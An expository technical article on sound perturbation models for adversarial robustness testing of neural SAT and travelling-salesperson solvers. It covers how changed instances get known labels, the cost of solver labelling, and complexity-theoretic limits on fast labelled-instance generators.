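# Sound perturbation models in adversarial robustness: testing with changed problems whose correct answer is known

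## Adversarial testing, hard problems and neural solvers

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers measure it by taking inputs whose correct answers they know, searching for small changes that make the model fail, and counting how often they succeed. They also need to know the correct answer to each changed input, which may differ from the original answer. With photographs, they usually presume that a change too faint to notice leaves the answer the same. They cannot presume this for a logical formula or a route-planning problem, because a tiny edit can reverse the answer, but sometimes they can prove what the new answer is. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks on this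 basis for two classic computer science problems. They call a rule for changing inputs "sound" when the correct answer to every permitted change is provably known.

### Attacks and budgets

An instance is one concrete problem or input, such as one formula, one set of cities or one picture, and its label is the correct answer. An attack begins with a seed instance, which already has a label, and with a perturbation model, the rule that fixes which changed versions of the seed the attacker may produce. Among those versions the attacker searches for the one on which the model does worst. The usual yardstick is the loss, the same measure of error that training drives down. The attacker leaves the model as it is and drives the loss up by altering the input. In the notation of Geisler and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attack computes

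max ℓ(f(x′), Y′) over all x′ in G(x, Y), where Y′ = h(x′, x, Y).

Here x is the seed instance and Y its solution, f is the model, ℓ is the loss, and G(x, Y) is the set of changed instances that the perturbation model allows. The function h gives the solution Y′ of the changed instance. If h gives a wrong solution for any changed instance, the attack will probably find that instance, because the attack searches for high loss, and the loss is high when an accurate model's output is compared with a wrong solution.

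Trying every allowed change is rarely possible, so the search uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Geisler and colleagues use projected gradient descent. Each step moves the instance in the direction that raises the loss, then brings it back into the permitted set if it has left. The attack keeps the worst instance it finds, but this may not be the worst that exists. A model's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker.

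The budget limits how much an attack may change an instance, for example by adding at most five cities to a map. In image tests, the budget also has to keep the label correct, since a picture altered far enough becomes a meaningless grey. A heavily altered formula, however, still has a definite answer. For such problems, Geisler and colleagues treat the budget as a limit on how far test instances may differ from the kind the model trained on.

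### Satisfiability and the travelling salesperson

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. A small example is

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b).

The variables a and b are each true or false, and ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each appearance of a variable, with or without a "not", is a literal. Literals joined by "or" make a clause, so this formula has three clauses and six literals. A formula that consists of clauses joined by "and" is in conjunctive normal form. Requiring this form is no real restriction, because every formula has a counterpart in it that is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and only proportionally longer (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018, *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*).

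A satisfying assignment gives each variable a truth value so that every clause contains at least one true literal. Two variables allow four assignments, and each clause of the example rules out one. The first clause rules out both variables being false, the second rules out a true with b false, and the third rules out both being true. Only a false with b true remains, so the formula is satisfiable.

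Deleting ¬b from the last clause leaves ¬a, which is true under the assignment, so the assignment still works. Deleting ¬a instead leaves ¬b, so b must be false. The first clause then requires a to be true and the second requires a to be false, so no assignment works. Both edits remove one of the six literals, but only the second changes the label, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether the label stays the same here.

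Engineers care about SAT because they can rewrite problems in hardware verification, planning or scheduling as formulas and pass them to an exact solver, a program that always returns the correct answer. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, but it is often shorter in practice, and modern SAT solvers have handled useful formulas with millions of variables.

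The travelling salesperson problem (TSP) gives a list of cities and the distances between them. The optimisation form asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The decision form asks whether a tour exists that is no longer than a given target length. Anyone who knows the length of the shortest tour can immediately answer the decision form for any target. Finding that length by checking every tour is impractical even for small maps, since 20 cities already allow 19!/2 tours, about 60 quadrillion. Exact solvers such as Concorde avoid most of that work by eliminating large groups of tours at a time.

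Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a tour can be slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is the optimality gap, which is the tour's extra length as a percentage of the shortest possible length. A tour of length 10.2 has a gap of 2% when the shortest possible length is 10.

### Checking an answer and finding one

SAT and the decision form of TSP both belong to NP, a class of yes-or-no problems. In an NP problem, every instance whose answer is yes has a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a computer check the answer quickly. The check runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the instance's size. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and the computer checks it by finding a true literal in each clause. For the decision form of TSP, the certificate is a tour, and the computer checks it by adding up the distances.

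The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Whether SAT also belongs to coNP is a famous open question. One can always prove that an unsatisfiable formula has no solution by showing that every assignment fails, but a formula with 40 variables has more than a trillion assignments. Many unsatisfiable formulas have much shorter proofs (the edited example above needed one sentence), but nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for all of them. Most researchers assume that none exists, which amounts to assuming that NP and coNP differ. This assumption is unproved, and *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators* (Krajicek, 2026) derives it only from other unproved hypotheses.

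A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that SAT has this property, and the decision form of TSP has it too, so a fast method for either would give a fast method for both and for tens of thousands of other problems. The optimisation form of TSP, which requires a shortest tour rather than a yes-or-no answer, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Its answers are also harder to check, because adding up the distances gives a tour's length but does not show that no other tour is shorter.

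Whether fast methods for these problems exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026 according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. An algorithm from the autumn of 2026 refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. In another post there, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers already in use, so computing an exact label should take as long in practice as it did before.

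An attacker who has a satisfying assignment for the seed formula can quickly check whether it still satisfies an edited version. An unsatisfiable seed has no such assignment, so the attacker needs some other argument that the edited formula is still unsatisfiable.

### Three neural solvers

A neural solver is a neural network trained to answer combinatorial problems directly. The three that Geisler and colleagues attack are graph neural networks that learned from solved instances. Such a network represents an instance as nodes joined by edges, attaches a list of numbers to each part, and repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring parts. Training adjusts the update rule. The rule does not depend on the number of nodes, so one network can accept instances of any size, though it may not do well on them.

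NeuroSAT, by Selsam and colleagues, is a neural network that predicts whether a formula in conjunctive normal form is satisfiable. It represents the formula as a graph with one node for each clause and two for each variable, one for each literal (the variable and its negation). An edge links each literal to every clause that contains it. After 26 rounds of updating, the network computes one number for each literal, and the average of these numbers determines the prediction. On new random formulas with 40 variables, the prediction was right 85% of the time, with 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones. Although the network was trained only on yes-or-no labels, Selsam and colleagues could also use its internal numbers to find a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, which proves that those formulas are satisfiable.

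In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems* (2018), Prates, Avelar and colleagues trained a neural network on the decision version of the travelling salesman problem. Given the distances between cities and a target cost, the network returns a probability that a tour within the target exists. To make the training questions, they scattered 20 to 40 random points on a square, computed the optimal cost with Concorde, and turned each map into two questions. One set the target 2% above the optimum, so the answer was yes, and the other set it 2% below, so the answer was no. The network answered 80% of new questions of this kind correctly.

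*An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019) presents a network for the optimisation form of the problem, which Geisler and colleagues call ConvTSP. The network takes the coordinates of the cities and estimates, for every pair, the probability that the shortest tour links them directly. A conventional search then builds a valid tour from the likely links. With a search that kept 1,280 candidate tours, the average optimality gap on 50-city maps was 0.26%.

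None of these networks rivals a conventional solver, as their designers acknowledge. Selsam and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether a neural network can carry out precise logical search at all. A more practical design keeps the conventional solver and uses a network to guide it. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) used a relative of NeuroSAT to suggest which variables the solver MiniSat should try first, and MiniSat then solved 10% more of the problems from a 2018 solver competition within the time limit. Bad suggestions waste time but cannot produce a wrong answer, because MiniSat still does the reasoning. A neural solver that answers alone has no such protection, so how far to trust it depends on how well its accuracy has been measured.

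### Why accuracy on fresh instances can flatter

The accuracy figures above come from new instances that the researchers generated in the same way as the training instances. Such a test exposes a network that has merely memorised its training set, but not one that relies on a quirk of the generator, because the new instances have the same quirk. For example, if a generator happened to make its satisfiable formulas shorter than its unsatisfiable ones, a network could score perfectly by length alone. To guard against this, Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ only in the negation of a single literal.

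Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) observed the effect in an experiment in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*. They trained networks to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of seed instances with an exact program, then multiplied each seed a hundredfold with rewrites that preserve the label. The networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new instances made the same way, but did worse on two sets that were labelled by a solver and not passed through the rewrites. Accuracy dropped further on the set that had the same even balance of yes and no answers as the training data, so a change in that balance cannot explain the result. They also prove that, if NP and coNP differ, every fast generator of labelled instances for an NP-hard problem covers only an easier part of it.

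The two route networks show similar drops in performance when the instances change. Prates and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 80% to 64% when they replaced distances on a plane with random distances for which no detour is shorter than the direct way. With entirely random distances it fell to 50%, no better than guessing. When Joshi and colleagues tested the version of their network trained on 20-city maps on 50-city maps, the gap rose to 34%. The crude rule of always travelling to the nearest unvisited city has a gap of about 23% on such maps.

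NeuroSAT held up better on formulas quite unlike its training set. Selsam and colleagues produced these formulas by translating small graph puzzles, such as colouring a graph with few colours. After 512 rounds of updating, they could extract solutions for 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas. This is evidence of transfer, though only for formulas that have a solution.

All of these checks require someone to think of another source of instances and then label them, and they report averages, which an unusual kind of failure barely changes. An attack starts from a labelled instance and uses the model's gradients to search for a nearby one that the model gets wrong. This search can find instances that the training generator would never have produced. Geisler and colleagues run it for 500 steps on each formula. Exact solvers are too slow to call at every step on instances of realistic size, so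 the perturbation model has to provide a fast way to determine the label.

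## What makes a perturbation model sound and efficient

Geisler and colleagues work out the answer to each changed instance from the answer to its seed, so they don't need to call a solver during an attack. Whether this works depends on how they choose G, the set of permitted changes, and h, the function that gives the new answer.

### The functions G and h

A combinatorial problem has an instance x, a finite set of candidate solutions, and a cost for each candidate. A correct solution is a candidate with the lowest cost. In the travelling salesperson problem, x is the map, the candidates are the possible tours, and the cost of a tour is its length. For a yes-or-no problem such as SAT, the attacker usually needs only the label, not a full solution.

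Both G and h take the seed's solution Y as an input. G needs Y because the set of safe edits can depend on it, and h builds the new answer from it.

The perturbation model is sound if, for every changed instance x′ in G(x, Y), h(x′, x, Y) is provably a correct answer to x′. It is efficient if h runs in polynomial time and does not run a solver on x′.

The earlier formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) is true only when a is false and b is true. There are six ways to delete one literal from it. If h always returns "satisfiable" and G allows all six deletions, the perturbation model is not sound, because deleting b from the first clause or ¬a from the last one makes the formula unsatisfiable. With the same h, if G allows only deletions that leave every clause with a literal that is true under the known assignment, four deletions remain, and the perturbation model is both sound and efficient.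 Allowing all six deletions and having h call an exact solver would be sound but not efficient.

A simple h can therefore be correct if G is narrow enough, and most of the design work goes into G. A G that contains only the seed is sound and efficient but useless, so a good perturbation model also has to allow enough changes for an attack to find failures.

### Comparing the output with the right answer

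*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three definitions of a successful attack that researchers have used. Depending on the definition, an attack succeeds when the model's output on the changed input x′ differs from its output on the seed x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of x′. Only the last, which the paper calls the error-region definition, guarantees that the model has made a mistake. The three definitions agree if the model is right about x and no permitted change alters the true label.

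Otherwise the definitions can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues studied a simple task on random strings of bits, in which the label is "yes" when every bit in a certain set is 1. Suppose the set has ten bits and the model has learned the rule perfectly. Changing the model's output then takes about five flips on average. If success is judged by comparing the new output with the earlier one, this counts as a successful attack, even though both outputs are correct. Under the error-region definition, no attack on this model can succeed. Comparing outputs can also make a bad model look robust. If the model wrongly requires 100 bits to be 1 when the true rule requires only two, changing its output takes about 50 flips on average, but reaching a string that it gets wrong takes at most three.

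The objective of Geisler and colleagues follows the error-region definition, because h returns the answer to the changed instance. Most work on robustness cannot follow this definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for changed inputs are usually missing, and uses the true label of the original input instead. A sound and efficient perturbation model supplies the missing labels.

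### Sound changes that alter the answer

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues count an attack only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the changed input the same label as before. Soundness is a looser requirement because the answer may change as long as h returns the new one. Adding a city to a map always changes the shortest tour, since the tour must now visit that city. Adding the clauses (a) and (¬a) to a formula always makes it unsatisfiable, so h can return "unsatisfiable" without processing the rest. Geisler and colleagues mention edits of this kind for SAT but keep the label fixed in their attacks on yes-or-no problems.

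If a perturbation keeps the label fixed, a model that answers "satisfiable" to everything survives every attack on a satisfiable seed. Geisler and colleagues attack both satisfiable and unsatisfiable seeds, so such a model would still fail on half of them. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that language models did tend to call all formulas satisfiable and could still score highly on the usual measures. They therefore built pairs of minimally different formulas with opposite labels, which they labelled with an exact solver, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Label-changing edits could in principle produce such pairs without a solver, although a formula that contains both (a) and (¬a) is too obviously unsatisfiable to be much of a test.

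### Coverage and realism

A perturbation model is sound if every instance it can reach has the correct label, even if it reaches only a few. Yehuda and colleagues call a generator of labelled instances complete if every instance has a non-zero chance of appearing. The four safe deletions above are sound but incomplete, because they produce four correctly labelled formulas and miss all the others. A program that writes random formulas and guesses their labels can produce every formula, but many of its labels will be wrong.

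A correctly labelled instance may still be unlikely to occur in practice. Yehuda and colleagues warn that building instances by rewriting, so that the label is known in advance, can bias the data towards unrealistic examples. Geisler and colleagues argue that every changed formula or map is still a valid problem, and that a general-purpose solver should do well wherever its problems come from. That is a good argument if the aim is a general-purpose solver, but it matters less to a delivery company that plans routes in one city and knows what its maps look like. A sound attack proves that the model's answer is wrong, but researchers have to measure separately how often users would meet such an instance.

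### Sound verifiers

"Sound" has a different meaning in research on neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove something about a network's output for every input in a region. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) call a verifier sound if the region contains no counterexample whenever the verifier reports a proof. To test this, they trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, so they knew in advance that certain proofs were impossible. They found bugs in three leading verifiers. The field's annual competition penalises such errors heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one, but its organisers generally do not know the right results beforehand (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

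The soundness of a perturbation model depends on h, but a verifier's proof is only about the model f. In the usual robustness test, the verifier takes the label of one original input and checks that the model gives this label throughout the region around it. It does not check that the label is correct throughout the region. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier with a proof of this kind for 87% of its test pictures of handwritten digits. They altered digits, within the limits covered by the proof, so that people would read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the pictures altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid because the output stayed the same, but the original label was no longer correct. Proving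 that a model answers correctly after every permitted change therefore requires both a sound perturbation model and a proof about the model's output.

### Tied and moving answers

An instance can have several correct solutions, but h returns only one. For example, if three cities lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and a fourth lies at its centre, there are three shortest tours, each going round the triangle with a detour through the centre on one side. Any two share only two of their four links. If the loss compares tours link by link, a model that returns a different shortest tour from the one h returns appears to be half wrong.

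The correct answer also changes during the attack, because moving an added city changes the length of the shortest tour and may change its route. Suppose the shortest tour of the seed has length 10, the extra city raises this to 11, and the model returns a tour of length 11.22. The model's tour is 12.2% longer than the seed's shortest tour, but only 2% longer than the shortest tour that includes the new city. An attack guided by the first figure would push the new city as far away as it could, and even a perfect solver would seem to fail. Geisler and colleagues therefore recompute h at every step of the attack, which is practical only because h is efficient.

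The optimality gap solves both problems if it is measured against Y′, the tour that h returns for the changed map. The gap depends only on lengths, so every optimal tour of a map has a gap of zero. It uses the current Y′, so the model in the example gets a gap of 2%. Because the gap is a percentage of the length of Y′, an attack can't increase it just by making every tour longer.

Geisler and colleagues found it hard to run gradients through the search that turns ConvTSP's link probabilities into a tour, so they let the attack maximise a link-by-link loss and then reported the optimality gap of the resulting tour. A tie between optimal tours could therefore mislead the attack, but an optimal tour would still not count as a failure in the reported results. SAT avoids this problem because a formula with many satisfying assignments still has only one label.

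Another way to handle ties is to compare the model's output with every correct solution and keep the smallest loss. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (2020) gives an example where training this way fails. One constant answer would fit all ten training examples, but the method learns a rule that gets one of them wrong. This would not affect an attack on a trained model, but the attacker would need a list of all the correct solutions and usually has just one.

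### The seed label

All of this assumes that the seed's solution is correct. If it is not, h can pass the error on to the changed instances. A published benchmark by Heule, Kauers and Seidl, which expresses questions about multiplying 3 × 3 matrices as SAT problems, provides an example of wrong labels. It described ten formulas as expected to be unsatisfiable, but *SAT Certificates for the Matrix-Multiplication Challenges over F2* (Palladinos, 2026) gives satisfying assignments for all ten. The formulas required certain terms to be present but did not forbid extra ones, so they allowed more solutions than the benchmark's description suggested.

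Nobody had claimed a proof for those ten labels. But if an attacker had used one of those formulas as an unsatisfiable seed, h could have returned "unsatisfiable" for changed formulas that are satisfiable. The attack would then have favoured the formulas that the model correctly called satisfiable.

Satisfiable seeds are safer because each comes with a satisfying assignment that certifies the answer. Even the assignments that Palladinos published, which cover 26,541 variables each, are easy to check. For an unsatisfiable seed, the attacker has to trust an exact solver or check a proof that may be very long.

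For routes, a wrong seed solution tends to cause a smaller error. Geisler and colleagues describe their Concorde tours as near-optimal, but their rule for adding cities assumes an optimal tour. If the reference tour for a changed map has length 10.05 and the true optimum is 10, the measured gap for a model's tour of length 10.2 is about 1.5% instead of 2%.

Since h starts from Y, someone must solve the seed before h can label anything. After that, h can label many other instances without anyone solving them. For example, suppose a satisfiable formula has 50 clauses and 250 literals. An attacker who keeps one true literal in each clause may delete any of the other 200. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to delete ten of them, and a single satisfying assignment is enough to label all the resulting formulas. However, these formulas all share that assignment, so they make a much narrower test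 than the same number of formulas solved separately.

### What the budget measures

A budget that is supposed to keep the label unchanged is easy to get wrong. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) checked common budgets, which limit how many of a node's links an attacker can change, on artificial networks where the true class of every node was known. In one setting, the attacker could change as many links as the node already had, plus two. For 99.4% of the nodes tested, this allowed a change that altered the node's true class. A model that kept its old answer in these cases would have passed the usual robustness test even though the answer was now wrong.

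With a sound perturbation model, h gives the correct label after every permitted change, however large, so the budget only limits the distance from the training data. A failure after a large change is still a real failure, but one after a small change is more worrying because it happens closer to the instances on which the model is supposed to do well.

The budget measures that distance only roughly. A percentage of literals is not comparable to a number of cities, and neither measures how unusual the changed instance is. Adding five cities to a 20-city map makes a 25-city map, which is still within the range of 20 to 40 cities used to train the decision network. If the new map is unlike the training data, the reason is where the cities were added, which the budget does not measure.

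## Why exact labels are costly and cheap ones incomplete

An exact solver makes a perturbation model sound no matter what changes G allows, but Geisler and colleagues set this option aside as intractable for realistic problem sizes. Building or editing instances so that the answer is known in advance is fast, but it cannot produce every instance. When they discuss training data, Geisler and colleagues call the choice between slow, complete labelling and fast, incomplete labelling a "Catch-22". How much this trade-off matters depends on the size and kind of the instances.

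### What solver labels cost

Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, timed both ways of getting labels. They used random formulas with three literals per clause and about 4.26 clauses per variable. Near this ratio, random formulas switch abruptly from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, and they are unusually hard for their size. Each measurement is the time taken to produce one satisfiable formula and one unsatisfiable formula. The conventional method generates random formulas and runs CaDiCaL, a leading exact solver, until it has one of each. Their own method constructs both formulas around a known answer, without calling a solver. The times below are medians of 200 repetitions, in milliseconds.

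| Variables | Clauses | Labels from CaDiCaL | Labels built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 213 | 2.26 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 426 | 8.98 | 3.64 |
| 150 | 639 | 66.1 | 5.47 |
| 200 | 852 | 525 | 7.42 |
| 250 | 1,064 | 4,080 | 9.32 |
| 500 | 2,129 | about 10⁸ (extrapolated) | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 4,258 | about 10¹⁶ (extrapolated) | 39.0 |

For a pair with only 20 variables, trying every assignment took more than six seconds, while CaDiCaL took less than a millisecond. But from 150 variables upwards, every additional 50 variables multiply CaDiCaL's time by about eight, while the time for built-in labels grows roughly in proportion to the size of the formula. The measurements stop at 250 variables. Extending the trend gives a little over a day for one pair at 500 variables and about 300,000 years at 1,000. The last figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. If each additional 50 variables multiplied the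 time by seven instead of eight, it would still be about 40,000 years.

An attack of 500 steps on each of 1,000 formulas produces 500,000 changed formulas. If each label took as long as one of these pairs, labelling them all would take about 75 minutes at 100 variables and about 24 days at 250. A pair needs at least two solver calls, so a single label should take half as long or less. But these estimates multiply a median time, and a few very slow formulas could push the real total well above them. The work is also easy to split between processors, and a hundred of them would finish the 24-day job in under six hours.

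Calling the solver only on the final formula of each attack reduces the number of calls by a factor of 500. Labelling then takes about 9 seconds at 100 variables and 68 minutes at 250, but would still take about three years at 500. However, the search has to use the seed's label at every step, so once an edit reverses the true label, a correct answer looks like a failure. The final solver call rules out these false failures, so every failure the attacker reports is real. But the attack may have spent most of its steps on formulas the model gets right, and this will happen more often with better models.

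Solver labels are also hard to use in Geisler and colleagues' attack on formulas, which adds and removes fractions of a literal and converts them into whole edits only at the end. No solver can label a formula with a half-deleted literal, so the attacker would have to round the formula at every step before calling the solver.

### Unsatisfiable formulas without short proofs

Better engineering alone would not remove this exponential growth. CaDiCaL tries truth values until some clause fails, finds which choices caused the failure, and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. Each new clause follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, resolution combines them into one clause containing all their other literals. The formula is unsatisfiable if applying this rule repeatedly produces an empty clause, which no assignment can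 satisfy.

The edited example from earlier, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b), takes two steps. The first two clauses give (b), and (b) with (¬b) gives the empty clause.

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short resolution proof. His formulas state that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes without sharing. Counting shows that this is impossible, but resolution has no direct way to count, and the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with n. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that a similar result holds for random formulas with three literals per clause. If the number of clauses per variable is fixed and large enough, almost every such formula is unsatisfiable and needs a resolution proof whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables.

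This is because any small group of clauses in such a formula is easy to satisfy. The clauses overlap so little that each one in the group can be assigned its own variable, which can be set to satisfy it. A contradiction therefore requires a large share of the formula. Before reaching one, a resolution proof must derive some clause that depends on a medium-sized group of the original clauses. Many variables occur only once in that group, so they cannot be cancelled and remain in the derived clause, making it very long. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later proved that if every resolution proof of a formula with short clauses must contain such a long clause, then every resolution proof of it must also have a great many steps.

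These results do not depend on unproved assumptions such as NP ≠ coNP, but they apply only to resolution. In 1976 Stephen Cook found short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas by also allowing new variables that abbreviate combinations of old ones. The 2026 algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis does not conflict with these results, since an algorithm may use methods other than resolution. The results do limit solvers that depend mainly on resolution. CaDiCaL has some extra simplification rules, but otherwise its run on an unsatisfiable formula cannot be much shorter than the shortest resolution proof. On a satisfiable formula, it can stop once it finds a satisfying assignment.

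### Many instances are easier than that

"Intractable" describes the worst case, or families of formulas as hard as these. Formulas that describe circuits or programs have much more regular structure for a solver to exploit than random formulas near the threshold do. The timings by Gal and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how long a solver would take on a hardware engineer's formula, even one with many more variables.

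Problems that a neural network solves badly can still be quick to solve exactly. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 maps of 100 cities that raised a neural route-finder's optimality gap from 0.14% to 36%. Concorde, an exact solver, took 0.3 minutes to solve all 1,000, the same time as for 1,000 ordinary maps. With 200 cities, it took 0.6 minutes in both cases. At those speeds, it could label every step of a 500-step attack on 1,000 maps in two and a half hours for 100 cities, or five hours for 200.

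Geisler and colleagues attacked maps that had at most 40 cities before the attack added five more, and formulas with at most 100 variables. Going by these timings, they could have called a solver at every step. The comparison is rough for SAT, because their formulas were of a different random type, but it means that the practical case for efficient labels depends on larger instances than the ones they attacked.

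Exact methods can also solve much larger maps, but they take a long time. William Cook of the University of Waterloo and his collaborators have used Concorde to solve several very large travelling salesperson problems. The times below come from the university's *korea81998 Computation* and, for the stars, its *hyg109399*. Computing time is the total across all processors.

| Tour | Stops | Computing time | Elapsed time |
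|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites (2016) | 49,603 | 231 years | 10 months |
| UK pubs (2018) | 49,687 | 250 years | 18 months |
| Dutch monuments (2021) | 57,912 | 97 years | 6 months |
| Japanese stores (2024) | 40,426 | 43 years | 2 months |
| South Korean bars (2025) | 81,998 | 44 years | 3 months |
| Nearby stars, in three dimensions | 109,399 | 128 days | 10 days |

The tour of Korean bars is the largest solved on a road map, and the star tour may be the largest of any kind. The team also solved a set of 119,614 stars, but according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg119614*, that set splits into two separate problems. For 250,000 stars, the team could not prove that its best tour was the shortest. Waterloo's *250,000 Stars* gives the length of that tour as 979,419.1 parsecs, and the team could prove only that no tour is shorter than 979,414.9 parsecs. By contrast, Waterloo's *100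 stars* reports that Concorde found a tour of 100 stars and proved it shortest in under half a second on a desktop computer.

The star tour has more than twice as many stops as the pub tour but took about one seven-hundredth of the computing time, so difficulty does not depend on size alone.

Most of the effort goes into proving that a tour is the shortest. Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in finding good tours, received the Korean distances on 10 December 2024 and had a tour of the optimal length by the next day. Proving that no shorter one exists took about two more months. Concorde does this by first solving an easier problem in which a tour may use fractions of a link, as long as the fractions at each stop add up to two. The solution is never longer than the shortest tour, so its length is a lower bound. Concorde then raises the bound by adding rules that every real tour satisfies, such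 as the rule that at least two links must join any group of stops to the rest. When new rules no longer raise the bound enough, it splits the problem into tours that use a certain link and tours that do not, and works on each part separately. The proof is complete when the bound reaches the length of the known tour.

This method becomes impractical on some other maps at much smaller sizes. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs maps on which the number of these grouping rules must grow exponentially, including some in the plane with straight-line distances. Concorde's running time on these maps grows exponentially, even though its initial lower bound is very close to the right answer.

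A language model can sometimes solve a problem that conventional solvers have got stuck on. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the best solutions to three open problems from MIPLIB, a public library of optimisation problems, in 11 to 34 minutes each. That is fast for problems that had been open for years, but far too slow for an attack. At 11 minutes each, 500,000 labels would take more than ten years.

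### What every fast generator leaves out

Built-in labels avoid these running times, but Yehuda and colleagues proved that they have a different limit. Their theorem is about polynomial-time generators, which take a size n, make random choices, and output an instance of that size with its correct label.

Suppose a fast generator whose labels are always correct produces a formula and labels it unsatisfiable. Anyone with the random bits it used can rerun it and quickly check that it gives the same formula and label. Those bits are therefore a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. They look nothing like a logical proof, and there may be no quick way to work them out from the formula, but the definitions of NP and coNP require only that a certificate exists. The same argument works for formulas labelled satisfiable. Every instance the generator can produce therefore has a short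 certificate for its answer, so deciding those instances is a problem in both NP and coNP.

If the generator were complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have such a certificate, and SAT would belong to coNP. Every other problem in NP translates into SAT, so NP and coNP would be equal. If NP and coNP differ, no fast generator that always labels correctly is complete for SAT, and labelling the formulas such a generator produces is not NP-hard. Yehuda and colleagues extend the result to every NP-hard yes-or-no problem.

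To generate a satisfiable SAT formula, a program can choose a random assignment and then write random clauses that each contain at least one literal made true by that assignment. This procedure can produce every satisfiable formula, because each one has a satisfying assignment that the program could have chosen. However, no fast generator can cover all unsatisfiable formulas, because it cannot produce one that has no short certificate.

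The theorem does not show how many instances are missing or whether anyone would need them. A formula counts as covered even if it comes up only once in a trillion runs. Yehuda and colleagues say that the generated part of a problem is easier but not necessarily trivial, and that an easier part is enough for many applications. Their result also does not apply to training methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning, in which a route-finder can learn from the lengths of its own tours.

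The assumption that NP and coNP differ is unproved, and proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could answer any question in NP, whether the answer was yes or no, so NP and coNP would be the same. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related statement, that VP differs from VNP. This is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

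### Seeds that a solver has labelled

Geisler and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use an exact solver to label seed formulas and Concorde to find seed tours, then make the changed problems with fast edits. Yehuda and colleagues say in a figure caption that their result extends to data made this way, by a slow process followed by fast changes. Their proof does not cover this case, because its certificate is a rerun of the generator, and a rerun that includes an exact solver may take exponential time.

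The extension is false without further conditions. A program that writes random formulas and labels each with an exact solver is slow but complete, because it can produce every formula with its correct label. It stays complete if the attacker sometimes leaves a formula unedited.

The theorem holds for a fixed collection of seeds. Once the solver has labelled, say, 10,000 formulas, a checker can store them in a table with their labels. The certificate for a changed formula is then its seed's position in the table and the list of edits made to that seed. The solver's running time doesn't matter, because it never has to run again.

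A weaker version still holds if the collection grows with instance size, provided that the number of seeds for each size stays polynomial. The checker then needs a separate table for each size. If such a collection and its edits could reach every formula, every problem in coNP would have short certificates that a checker could verify using such tables. This would not quite imply NP = coNP, but complexity theorists think it almost as unlikely.

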